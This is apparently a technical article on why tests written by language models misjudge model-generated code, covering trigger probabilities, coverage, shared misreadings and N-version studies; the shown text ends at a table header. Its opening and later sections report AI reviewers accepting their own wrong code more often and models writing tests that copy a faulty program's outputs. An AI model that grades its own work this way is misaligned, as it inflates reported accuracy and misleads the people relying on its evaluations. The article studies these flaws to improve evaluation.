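In Cuadron and Gupta's code-review experiment, ten models judged finished implementations without being told who had written them, and they could write and run tests before deciding. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models' wrong implementations. They rejected 14–34% of their own correct implementations and 45–61% of other models' correct ones. At the midpoints of these ranges, a batch in which 60% of the implementations are correct would score about 76% if the reviewer had written it and 46% if another model had.

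These figures come from the verdicts of reviewers who could read the code, so they may not apply to a fixed test suite. The effect also varied between models: Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models', but four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference.

The evidence from test suites is less direct. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with correct programs from three other model families in place of the Qwen programs. After their wrong expected outputs had been replaced, Qwen2.5-14B's suites rejected 7.5% of these programs, compared with 3.6% of the Qwen programs. This fits the idea that a model's tests are more likely to accept code like its own. But the rate also rose for suites by Llama and Mistral models, from 3.5% to 12.3% and from 5.9% to 16.1%, although those models had not written the original programs. The rates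 may instead have risen because the new programs were more varied, or less like the reference solution that supplied the replacement outputs.

The false-reject rates in the table therefore cannot be used as the rates for the models' own code. Suppose Fable 5 were right 70% of the time and its suites accepted 87% of its wrong programs. If the suites also rejected 44% of its correct programs, the same rate as for correct human-written programs, they would understate its accuracy by 5 points. If they rejected only 10%, they would overstate it by 19 points.

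## Test inputs that never reach the fault

When test inputs don't trigger a fault, the pass rate can be too high even if every expected output is correct. This happened in the AtCoder experiment, where the pass rate was up to 5 points too high. Using more inputs helps, but how the generator chooses them often matters more.

### Trigger probability

The trigger probability of a wrong program is the chance that one generated input makes it give a wrong answer. Its usual symbol is θ, the Greek letter theta. One input misses the fault with probability 1 − θ, so *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − θ)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them exposes the fault is

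$$1-(1-\theta)^n$$

The programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do About It?* (2017) applies the same formula to bugs that appear only on some runs of a program. If a bug appears on 10% of runs, 43 runs give a 98.92% chance of seeing it at least once, and 44 runs bring the chance just above 99%. For small θ, a 99% chance takes about 4.6/θ inputs, so a fault that is a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as many tests. Passing every test also doesn't prove that a program is correct, since one that gives wrong answers on 5.8% of random inputs still has a 5% chance of passing 50 of them in a row.

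In the run-length task, the program with `<=` instead of `<` can fail only if two neighbouring numbers are equal. A list of 200,000 numbers has 199,999 neighbouring pairs. If all values from 1 to 1,000,000,000 are equally likely, each pair is equal with probability one in a billion, so the probability that a list contains an equal pair is at most 0.0002. θ is therefore at most 0.0002, and 50 such lists have at most a 1% chance of exposing the fault.

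The actual chance is far lower, because a tie changes the answer only if it creates a run longer than the longest strictly increasing one. In a random list of this length, the longest increasing run usually has eight or nine numbers, and very few ties join two runs into a longer one. θ is therefore below one in ten million, so even a million lists would probably miss the fault.

If the generator draws values from 1 to 3, a strictly increasing run can have at most three numbers. But of the 81 possible sequences of four such values, 15 never decrease, and the faulty program counts each of these as a run of at least four. A list of 200,000 numbers contains 50,000 separate blocks of four, so a single list is practically certain to expose the fault. In a list of two numbers, the values are equal a third of the time, so there is a 99% probability that twelve two-number lists will expose it too.

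The program is the same in both cases, but θ rises from almost zero to almost one. A trigger probability therefore depends on both the fault and how the inputs are generated, so a value measured with one generator may be useless for another.

Software testers have long tried to improve on random sampling with partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into groups and tests each group. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a statistical problem, summarises the early experiments. Duran and Ntafos found partition testing only slightly better than random testing, and Hamlet and Taylor confirmed this. Weyuker and Jeng then found that its value depends on the fault rate within each group. In the run-length task, grouping random lists by length would not help, because θ is tiny at every length. A group of two-number lists with equal values has a θ of 1, but a tester would create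 that group only if they suspected that ties matter.

### Inputs that generators tend to miss

Very small inputs can expose faults that thousands of larger ones miss. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model to judge contest programs and to support each rejection with an input that breaks the program. One of the programs it broke had full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad. The task was to build an array whose smallest and largest values over certain stretches match given numbers. The program used zero to mean "no minimum given", although zero was also a legal minimum. Given a 14-byte input that required a single number with a minimum of 0, the program reported that no such array exists, but [0] is a valid answer. Small inputs are easy to cover, and *AutoCode* (2025), a system that prepares contest problems, generates every combination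 of small values where the problem allows it.

Ties can also make a program too slow. Another program that passed every official test grouped cows by their strategy for a game, then ran a loop whose length was the square of the group's size. Deng and colleagues' model first tried 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answer. It then targeted the loop by giving all 200,000 cows the same strategy. Every game would be a tie, so the correct answer was zero, but the program needed 40 billion steps and exceeded the time limit.

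A slow program can easily pass a test with a large input if that input doesn't trigger the slow behavior. The run-length program that restarts its count from every position needs about 20 billion comparisons on a fully increasing list of 200,000 numbers, but only about 344,000 on a random list of the same length, because most runs in the random list end after one or two comparisons.

Random tests have the same weakness when the input is a tree, a branching structure common in contest problems. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asks for the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root and adds up the steps. If a generator builds a tree of 200,000 nodes by attaching each new node to a random earlier one, the nodes are about 12 steps from the root on average, and the program needs some 2.4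 million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it needs 20 billion. A random generator will practically never produce a chain, so whoever writes the tests has to specify one explicitly.

Slow programs may be especially common in generated code. Among the wrong programs that He and colleagues collected from GPT-4o and two small Qwen models, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. The comparison is rough because it covers only three models and the human programs came from a different set of problems. It may not hold for newer models.

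Overflow faults need large values, unlike ties, which need values from a small range. A 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, and a C++ program that adds up a list in such a variable gives wrong totals once the sum passes this limit. Ten random values up to a billion add up to about 5 billion on average, so almost any such list exposes the fault. Values from 1 to 3 never do, because even 200,000 of them add up to at most 600,000. The small-value generator that immediately exposes the `<=` mistake therefore can't expose the overflow, and large random values almost never expose the `<=` mistake.

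Programs can also reserve too little memory. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such programs for a task with up to a million numbers. One reserved space for 510,000 entries in an internal queue and failed only two of the ten official tests, while the other reserved space for 100,000 input values and failed only one. A model that writes out its test inputs directly will rarely reach such sizes. Directly written inputs are typically small, according to He and colleagues, who used generator programs for the large ones.

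Yes-or-no questions cause another problem, since random inputs may nearly always have the same answer. Suppose a task asks whether a network is connected, meaning that a path exists between any two points. A random network with 1,000 points and 10,000 links is disconnected only about twice in a million, usually because some point has no links. A program that prints "Yes" without reading its input would pass nearly every suite of such networks. To avoid this, He and colleagues have the model list the possible answers and write a separate generator for each.

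Some problems restrict their inputs so tightly that a generator has trouble producing any legal input. Luo and colleagues mention one in which every input must be a particular type of connected graph, and none of the methods they tested produced a valid test for it.

The experiment by He and colleagues indicates how much the choice of inputs matters. GPT-4o wrote the inputs and generators, and the expected outputs came from human-written solutions. The researchers measured precision, the share of passing programs that were correct, with three increasingly varied sets of inputs. The first contained up to ten inputs that the model wrote directly. The second added random inputs, or separate inputs for each possible answer. For the third, the model came up with flawed programs and wrote generators for inputs meant to make them fail.

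| Author of the programs | Directly written inputs | With random or answer-specific inputs added | With inputs aimed at flawed programs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42% | 65% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53% | 73% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 91% | 93% |
| People | 63% | 77% | 79% |

These are averages over four levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, only 8% of the 7B model's programs that passed the directly written inputs were correct, and the full set of inputs raised this to 56%. The share of correct programs that passed fell by less than 2 points on average, so the gains did not come from rejecting programs indiscriminately. But each step added both more tests and new kinds of tests, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

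The last step raised the 7B model's scores by 14 points, but those for GPT-4o and human programmers by only 2. He and colleagues think weaker programmers more often write code that works but is too slow, which larger and more varied tests would catch.

### Why more random tests stop helping

More tests catch more faults, but the gains soon become small. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, found that every model's score fell as the number of test cases rose, including those of reasoning models such as o4-mini. On 270 contest problems from 2024 and 2025, Ma and colleagues found that 20 random tests with correct outputs caught 77.84% of the wrong programs that people had submitted, and 50 caught 81.07%.

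On a larger set of AtCoder problems, 100 random tests caught 82.85% of the wrong programs, but they caught every known wrong program on only 21.89% of the problems. The full collection has about 37 wrong programs per problem. If the tests caught each of them independently with a probability of 82.85%, they would catch all 37 only 0.1% of the time. The missed programs must therefore cluster in certain problems, probably those that need an input the generator rarely produces.

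Ma and colleagues explain the levelling-off by the overlap between tests. Let *p* be the average chance that one test exposes an error, and let ρ be the average correlation between the tests' results, which measures how far they tend to catch the same programs. They treat *n* correlated tests as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. Putting it into the formula for independent tests gives an approximate upper limit on the detection rate:

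$$1-(1-p)^{1/\rho}$$

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, for example, detection cannot exceed 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, no matter how many random tests are run.

This cannot be right for a single program tested on independent inputs, because a failure on one input does not change the chance of failure on the next. ρ is therefore zero, and the detection rate is 1 − (1 − θ)^*n*, which approaches 100% as *n* grows for any θ above zero. The correlation appears only in an average over many programs, where a program that fails the first test is more likely to have an obvious fault and so more likely to fail the second.

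A mixture of common and rare faults produces the same flat curve even without a limit. Suppose 80% of the wrong programs have a θ of 0.1 and the other 20% have a θ of 0.00001.

| Random tests per problem | Common faults caught | Rare faults caught | All faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0.01% | 52% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 0.1% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 1.0% | 80.2% |
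| 100,000 | practically 100% | 63% | 92.6% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

Between 100 and 1,000 tests, the detection rate stays near 80% because the tests have found nearly all the common faults but few of the rare ones. This plateau is not a ceiling on random testing. For this mixture, *p* is 0.08 and ρ is about 0.022, so the formula of Ma and colleagues predicts a limit of 98%. The actual detection rate passes that limit after about 230,000 tests.

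The mistake is in replacing the correlated tests with a smaller number of independent ones. This smaller set has the right variance, which is enough for judging the precision of an average. But the probability of detecting a fault depends on the chance that no test fails, which can be very different for two sets of tests with the same variance. Ma and colleagues present the formula as an approximation, and their advice to make tests more varied does not depend on it.

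If θ is exactly zero, more inputs from the same generator will never expose the fault. For example, a generator that always picks distinct numbers never produces a tie, so it cannot expose the `<=` mistake. This matters for model-written tests because the inputs in a suite often come from the same few generators, and even independent draws from a generator will all miss the faults it cannot reach.

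Combining tests from more than one model can catch some of the faults that a single model's tests miss. Ma and colleagues mixed random inputs from DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B for Codeforces problems. Averaged over suites of up to 50 tests, the mixed inputs caught every known wrong program on 26% of the problems, compared with 20% for DeepSeek's inputs alone and 17% for Qwen's.

Earlier work on random testing also found that some faults are much rarer than others. *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012) compares finding faults to collecting coupons, where the rare ones take the longest to turn up. Its data from AutoTest, a tool that tests object-oriented programs, fit a pattern in which the probability of finding a fault falls exponentially from one fault to the next. If each fault is ten times rarer than the one before, for instance, each takes ten times as many tests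 to find as the last.

Luo and colleagues found that model-written tests catch common faults in contest programs far more often than rare ones. For each problem, they recorded which official tests each wrong program failed. They discarded programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, then selected a small group whose failure patterns overlapped as little as possible. For one problem, this reduced 96 wrong programs to 8. Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning switched on, then wrote generators for random and edge-case inputs for 100 problems. The resulting tests caught nearly 100% of all the wrong programs but just over 50% of the selected ones.

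The tests were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the programs. A large collection of wrong submissions contains many copies of the same few obvious mistakes, so a suite can reject nearly all the submissions and still miss the unusual mistakes. The selection deliberately favours unusual mistakes, so 50% is not the rate to expect for a typical batch of generated code. Luo and colleagues also varied the number of tests per problem. Doubling the smallest suites brought the largest gain, and gains generally began to shrink at three times the original size.

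For a reference-output suite with *n* independent inputs, the false-accept rate *m* is the average of (1 − θ)^*n* over the model's wrong programs. In the 80/20 mixture, *m* is about 20% with either 100 or 1,000 tests. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would therefore score about 68% on either suite. Both scores would be about 8 points too high, so their similarity doesn't show that the smaller suite was thorough enough.

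### Line coverage and mutation score

Programmers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the suite runs. Low coverage is a warning, because a suite can't expose a fault in a line it never runs. High coverage is much less informative. In the run-length program, the single input [1,3,2] runs every line and takes both paths through the `if` statement, so branch coverage, the share of such paths taken, is also complete. The faulty program still returns the correct answer, 2, because the input has no equal neighbours.

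Mutation testing is a more demanding check on a test suite. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with a small change such as `<` replaced by `<=`, and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. A mutant is "killed" if a test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, distinguish two versions. The raw score covers all mutants of the method under test, while the normalised score covers only those whose altered code the suite runs.

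For a correct run-length program, the mutant with `<=` is the faulty program. The input [1,3,2] runs the altered line but does not kill this mutant, whereas [2,2] does. The mutation score can therefore reveal a weakness in the tests that line coverage misses. But the score depends on which changes the tool makes, and real mistakes, such as misreading the problem statement, may be very different from those changes.

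Zhao and colleagues examined how well these measures predict whether tests detect real bugs. They used 318 methods from open-source Java projects, each in a buggy and a corrected version. Eleven language models wrote more than 100,000 tests in total for the two versions. Two of the models ran both with and without reasoning, which gave 13 sets of results. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

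When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, those whose tests had higher coverage tended to detect more bugs. Across the 13 sets, the share of bugs detected had a correlation of 0.86 with branch coverage, 0.62 with statement coverage (which is close to line coverage) and 0.86 with the raw mutation score. The correlation with the normalised mutation score was only 0.49, which was not statistically significant. The number of tests does not seem to explain these results, because the correlation with branch coverage was still 0.86 when every suite had five tests.

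Among samples of suites from the same model, the correlation between coverage and detection was typically below 0.2. The correlation is probably stronger across models because more capable models both cover more code and choose better test cases, so coverage and detection rise together without one causing the other. The evidence is also limited to 13 data points from 11 models, and all the bugs came from Java projects. The results support using branch coverage to compare models in this setting, but they give little reason to prefer one suite over another from the same model because it covers more code.

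When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, both within each model and across models. Models often treated the buggy behaviour as intended and wrote tests that required it, so a suite could run the faulty line and still pass.

Mutation scores don't help here either. Zhao and colleagues left them out for buggy code because the method requires all the tests to pass on the original program, which rules out the tests that expose its bug. The score could also mislead. In the run-length program, if a tool changes the faulty `<=` to `<`, the "mutant" is the correct program. The direct test that wrongly expects 4 for [1,2,2,3] would kill this mutant and raise the suite's score, although the test enforces the mistake.

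## Expected outputs that repeat the model's misunderstanding

Better test inputs don't expose a bug when the expected output repeats the program's mistake, as in the test that expects 4 for [1,2,2,3]. How often the two share a mistake depends on why the model's expected outputs are wrong.

### Misreadings and slips

A model can misread the problem, for example by taking "strictly increasing" to allow equal neighbours, or read it correctly but make a mistake working out the answer.

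When a model misreads a problem, its wrong answers follow a consistent rule. If it wrongly allows equal neighbors in a run, it expects the longest run to be 4 in [1,2,2,3], 2 in [2,2] and 3 in [5,5,6]. The run-length program with `<=` returns the same values. Adding tests based on the same misreading will never reveal the error, and a correct program fails all three of these tests.

A slip doesn't follow a rule like this. If the model miscounts and writes 2 as the expected output for [4,7,9,1], where the answer is 3, the correct program and the faulty one both return 3 and fail the test. Slips therefore mostly cause tests to reject correct programs.

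Questions with few possible answers are an exception. If the answer is yes or no, a wrong expected output always matches a wrong program output on the same input, even when the two errors have different causes. With numerical answers, unrelated errors rarely match.

A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code will often misread it again when it writes the tests, because it works from the same statement with the same training. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. They had models explain how to solve contest problems, then gave each model its own explanations before it wrote the code. Explanations by human experts raised scores considerably, but the models' own made little difference, and flawed ones could lower scores. The models apparently used the same understanding of a problem to explain the solution and to write the code.

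A model that misreads a task can repeat the mistake in its tests' expected outputs, even if it doesn't see the code when writing them. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that tests written from faulty code also repeat the code's faults.

### How 30 misreadings can give a score of 58 or 88

Suppose a model writes programs for 100 problems and misreads 30 of them, so its true accuracy is 70%. It then writes a test suite for each problem and again misreads 30. If the two sets of misreadings are independent, the model will misread about 9 problems both times (30% of the first 30). If it tends to misread the same problem statements, the overlap might be 24.

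| | Independent misreadings | Mostly shared misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tests both right (pass) | 49 | 64 |
| Only the code misreads (fail) | 21 | 6 |
| Only the tests misread (fail) | 21 | 6 |
| Both misread (pass) | 9 | 24 |
| **Pass rate** | **58%** | **88%** |

The code is equally good in both columns. With independent misreadings, the tests reject 21 correct programs and accept 9 wrong ones, so the score is 12 points too low. With 24 shared misreadings, the tests reject 6 correct programs and accept 24 wrong ones, so the score is 18 points too high. In the pass-rate formula, the false-reject rate *r* falls from 30% to 9% and the false-accept rate *m* rises from 30% to 80%.

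If the overlap is *c* problems, the pass rate is 40 + 2*c*. An overlap of 15 gives exactly 70%, but the tests still give the wrong verdict on 30 problems. More generally, if self-written tests contain misreadings of *s* problems, they overstate accuracy when more than half of those misreadings also occur in the code (*c* > *s*/2).

The example assumes that every suite contains an input on which the right and wrong readings give different answers. If no suite did, all 100 programs would pass, because no test would trigger the faults. It also assumes that when the code and the tests are both based on a misreading of a problem, it is the same misreading. If that were true of only 12 of the 24 problems, the pass rate would be 76%. The example leaves out slips, which would lower both scores.

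### How often the expected outputs are wrong

Recent models still write many wrong tests. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) ran model-written tests on a reference implementation and counted the ones it passed as valid. The Python problems came from BigCodeBench-Hard, which requires many libraries, and LBPP, a set of 161 problems written to avoid overlap with older benchmarks. The table gives the share of valid tests.

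| Model and problem set | Tests written in one go | Two steps and a majority vote | After a check against the model's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, BigCodeBench-Hard | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini, LBPP | 70% | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench-Hard | 62% | 76% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Coder, LBPP | 54% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemma (12B), BigCodeBench-Hard | 35% | 51% | 90% |
| Gemma (12B), LBPP | 38% | 53% | 84% |

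In the two-step method, the model first wrote test scenarios without answers. It then completed each scenario several times, and the researchers kept the most frequent completion. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, such as slips, but keeps any error the model makes most of the time. The vote itself added only 3 to 13 points. After the vote, 28% of GPT-5-mini's tests on BigCodeBench-Hard and 23% on LBPP were still invalid, so the model probably repeated many of its errors across attempts.

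Taherkhani and colleagues had two graduate students sort 100 invalid tests by cause, and a third settled their disagreements. In 55 of the tests, the model had misread the task in a broad sense. It expected behaviour that the description never asked for in 28 tests, such as changing a list in place when the function only has to return a sorted list. It misunderstood what the function should do in 15 and misread an edge case in 12. Another 12 invalid tests resulted from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. The rest called library functions incorrectly (19), broke the input limits (7) or got the output format wrong (7). The students had no category for calculation errors, so they may have counted some under other causes.

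When a model writes an incorrect test, the mistake is usually in the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, had written for seven benchmarks. On every benchmark, the expected output was wrong in at least about 80% of these tests, and the input was wrong in the rest. The percentages fit counts such as 3 out of 35 and 14 out of 69, so the samples were probably small.

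Earlier models had the same difficulty. Li and Yuan (2024), in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, removed the worked examples from problem statements and asked for up to five tests per problem. About 84% of GPT-4's tests were correct on HumanEval, but only 58% were correct on 39 hard LeetCode problems. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 74% and 39%.

Li and Yuan then had GPT-4 choose the inputs first and work out each answer in small steps, running short pieces of Python. This raised its accuracy on the hard problems from 58% to 72%, removing about a third of the errors. Many of those errors were presumably slips in calculation, which running code helps avoid. The remaining errors are harder to classify. Some will be misreadings, but a model can also understand the problem and still write faulty Python.

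### Signs that code and tests share their errors

The last column of the table allows a rough estimate of how many wrong tests match the code, which the share of wrong tests does not show. For that column, Taherkhani and colleagues had the model write several programs, chose the one with the most support from the tests and the other programs, and discarded every test that it failed. Any wrong test that remains expects an output that the chosen program produces and the reference implementation does not.

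Of every 100 tests that GPT-5-mini wrote for BigCodeBench-Hard with the two-step method, 72 were valid and 28 were invalid. The check kept 95% of the valid tests, or about 68, and these made up 86% of all the tests it kept. It must therefore also have kept about 11 of the 28 invalid tests, or 40%. By the same calculation, it kept about 60% of the invalid tests from GPT-5-mini on LBPP, 30% and 35% of those from Qwen3-Coder on the two sets, and 10% and 20% of those from Gemma.

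The stronger models wrote fewer wrong tests, but a larger share of those matched their own code. The estimates are probably somewhat high, because the procedure favours programs that pass many tests. Some matches may also reflect a reasonable reading of an unclear description that differs from the reference. GPT-5-mini's 40% and 60% fall on either side of the example's one-half threshold, but they are shares of tests, while the threshold applies to whole problems.

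Models are also poor at spotting their own wrong tests. Zhang and colleagues asked models whether short test cases were correct, and QwQ-32B judged up to 90% of the official ones accurately. When models judged test cases they had written themselves, they mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. A misreading would produce this pattern, since a model that still misreads the problem will judge its wrong answer correct.

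Several studies compare the errors of different programs instead. Zhang and colleagues scored each faulty program 1 for every official test it passed and −1 for every one it failed, then compared pairs of programs by cosine similarity. For such scores, this equals the share of tests with the same result minus the share with different results. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, so they had the same result on more than 90% of the tests. Pairs from the same model were even more alike, while programs written by people varied more.

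This measure is hard to interpret because it counts shared passes as well as shared failures. If two programs each fail 5 of 100 tests but have no failures in common, they still have the same result on 90 tests and a similarity of 0.8. The difference between models and people may therefore partly reflect how many tests their programs fail. Ma and colleagues also found a difference when they plotted error patterns on a two-dimensional map, where the models' errors formed tight clusters and human errors spread out. But neither analysis compares the wrong answers, which must match for an error to be shared.

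*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions rather than code. In a dataset of 71 models, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Errors in the official answers could explain part of this agreement, because capable models that chose the correct option would all be marked wrong.

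### A false statement given to both the code and the tests

*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created a shared misunderstanding by adding one misleading sentence to programming tasks, such as a statement that the input list is sorted, while leaving the hidden tests unchanged. In a control version, the added sentence was true but irrelevant. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote 64 programs per task. A model then wrote tests from the same altered description, and the program that passed the most tests became the final answer.

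The false sentence lowered the share of correct final answers in each of 11 combinations of models and benchmarks, by 8.4 points on average. It also changed the test inputs. With the original HumanEval+ descriptions, 41% of the lists in the largest Qwen model's tests were unsorted. The share was 22% with the false sentence and 42% with the irrelevant one. For the smallest of the three Qwen models, the false sentence lowered the share from 44% to 34%.

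He, Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the expected outputs were wrong, but a model can score higher on its own tests even when every expected output is correct. For example, a program that works only on sorted lists will pass if every test uses a sorted list. A misunderstanding shared by the program and its tests can therefore also cause faults that no test triggers, which the 58-versus-88 example does not show.

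Writing more tests from the same description barely helped. The procedure sometimes chose a wrong program even though at least one of the 64 was correct. Going from 5 to 30 tests did not change how often this happened for the smallest Qwen model on HumanEval+, and lowered the rate by only 2.6 percentage points on MBPP.

Correcting the test writer's instructions did help. The researchers took programs that the smallest Qwen model had written from the misleading HumanEval+ descriptions and removed the false sentence only from the prompt for the tests. The share of wrong choices fell by 2.9 percentage points when the same model wrote the tests, 7.9 when the largest Qwen model did and 4.3 when GPT-4o-mini did. The false sentence had evidently misled GPT-4o-mini too, although it belongs to a different model family.

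The experiment shows the effect of a shared false belief, but it doesn't measure how often models form one by themselves. Also, if the description says that a list is sorted, a program that relies on this is following its instructions. In practice, the closest parallel is a mistake in the problem statement, which every model given the problem would read.

### Programs written independently can fail together

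Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Some engineers proposed checking software by running two such programs on many inputs and treating an output as correct whenever the programs agreed. Both methods depend on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same input only about once in a million.

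Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar points whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers first revised the specification to remove ambiguities, told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

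Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions, even when they work alone. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest. So having separate human authors doesn't guarantee independent errors either.

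*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs then made no mistakes on a million more inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

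Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. One condition depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, for instance, the smallest circle is as wide as the distance between the outer two, while the circle through all three can be enormous. The mistake appeared in programs by models from different companies and in all three languages. A model that used the same formula to work out expected outputs would wrongly classify such points as not fitting, and the faulty programs would pass.

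In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems of intermediate difficulty. Their measure compares shared failures with the number expected by chance, which avoids the weakness of cosine similarity. If two programs each fail 4 of 20 tests, chance alone would give them 0.8 shared failures on average. The overlap was significantly larger than chance for 66% of the pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases.

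The calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the overlap may exist only because many programs fail on hard inputs. Some shared failures also don't come from misreading the problem. On one problem, for example, many programs ran out of time on the same large inputs. Slow code cannot make an expected output wrong, because a model can know the right answer for an input that its program is too slow to handle.

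### How far a second model helps

Having a different model write the tests should reduce the number of shared errors, but the evidence suggests that many will remain. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a majority vote among five programs improved reliability, as a share of the gain possible if the programs failed independently. Five programs by the same model achieved 24% of that gain, and programs by different models achieved 44%. Votes that combined the least similar pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69%. Using different prompts for the same task helped very little, even when the prompts asked for unconventional solutions.

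Ron and colleagues report that a vote among three programs lowered the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and without it the average is about 173. Voting easily removes the errors of such an outlier. The remaining 131 failures are almost exactly what we would see if 18 of the 48 programs made the same mistake on the same 419 inputs. At least two of those 18 programs would be in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three, and their shared mistake would be the majority answer in those groups, for an average of 131 failures per group.

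Both studies compare programs with programs, and neither has a second model write the tests. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who graded models against another model's answers, much as a direct test uses a model's expected outputs. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the answers, especially those from the same company, because shared errors counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the supplied answers were wrong. Similarly, the GPT reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment caught more errors in other models' code than in their own, but still missed many.

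The second model's accuracy matters as well as its independence. In the example with 100 problems, the model's code misread 30, and its own tests gave a pass rate of 88%. Suppose a stronger model writes the tests instead and misreads only 10 problems, 8 of which the code also misreads. The tests would accept 8 wrong programs and reject 2 correct ones, for a pass rate of 76%. As before, 80% of the tests' misreadings also occur in the code, but the score is now 6 points too high instead of 18 because the stronger model misreads fewer problems.

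## Tests written after the model has seen its own code

A model can misread a task the same way in its code and its tests, even if it doesn't see the code while writing the tests. If the code is in the prompt or earlier in the conversation, the model may also work out what the program returns and use that as the expected output. The test then records what the program does instead of checking it against the task.

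The run-length program with `<=` returns 4 for [1,2,2,3] instead of 2. A model that sees only the problem statement has to work out the answer from it, but one that also sees the program has two conflicting sources and no indication that the code is the wrong one. Language models generate each piece of text based on everything before it, so the faulty line can influence every expected output that follows. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to how the models work and not just to poor prompts.

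Many tools show the model the code because they produce regression tests, which check that later changes don't alter what a program does. If the program is correct, its current output is the right expected result. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) examined 20 methods that use a model to write expected results. Of these, 75% put the program in the prompt and only 30% included a specification.

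If a model copied every expected output from the program, no correct program would fail (*r* = 0) and every wrong one would pass (*m* = 1), so the pass rate would be 100% whatever the true accuracy. Partial copying also raises the pass rate, but by less. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct, and seeing the code lowers *r* from 30% to 15% and raises *m* from 40% to 70%. The pass rate then rises from 58% to 79%, although the programs are the same.

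### Task first or code first

Konstantinou and colleagues tested this with five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. They kept programs that ran but gave at least one wrong answer, and discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. For each task, they then chose the program that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining faults were hard to expose.

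The models wrote tests for these programs under four conditions. In three of them, a new session contained only the task, only the faulty code, or both. In the fourth, the conversation contained the task, the faulty program as the model's reply, and then the user's request for tests. The models could revise their tests only to fix compilation errors. Many tools also make the model revise any test that the program fails, which would have removed the tests that expose faults.

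Test suites written from the task alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for suites written after the faulty code in the same conversation. The table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate dropped compared with working from the task alone. In the last three columns, the model also saw the code but was told to summarise it first, reason step by step about the expected behaviour (chain-of-thought), or check its finished tests by answering questions about them (chain-of-verification).

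| Model | Task and code | Same conversation | Summary first | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification |
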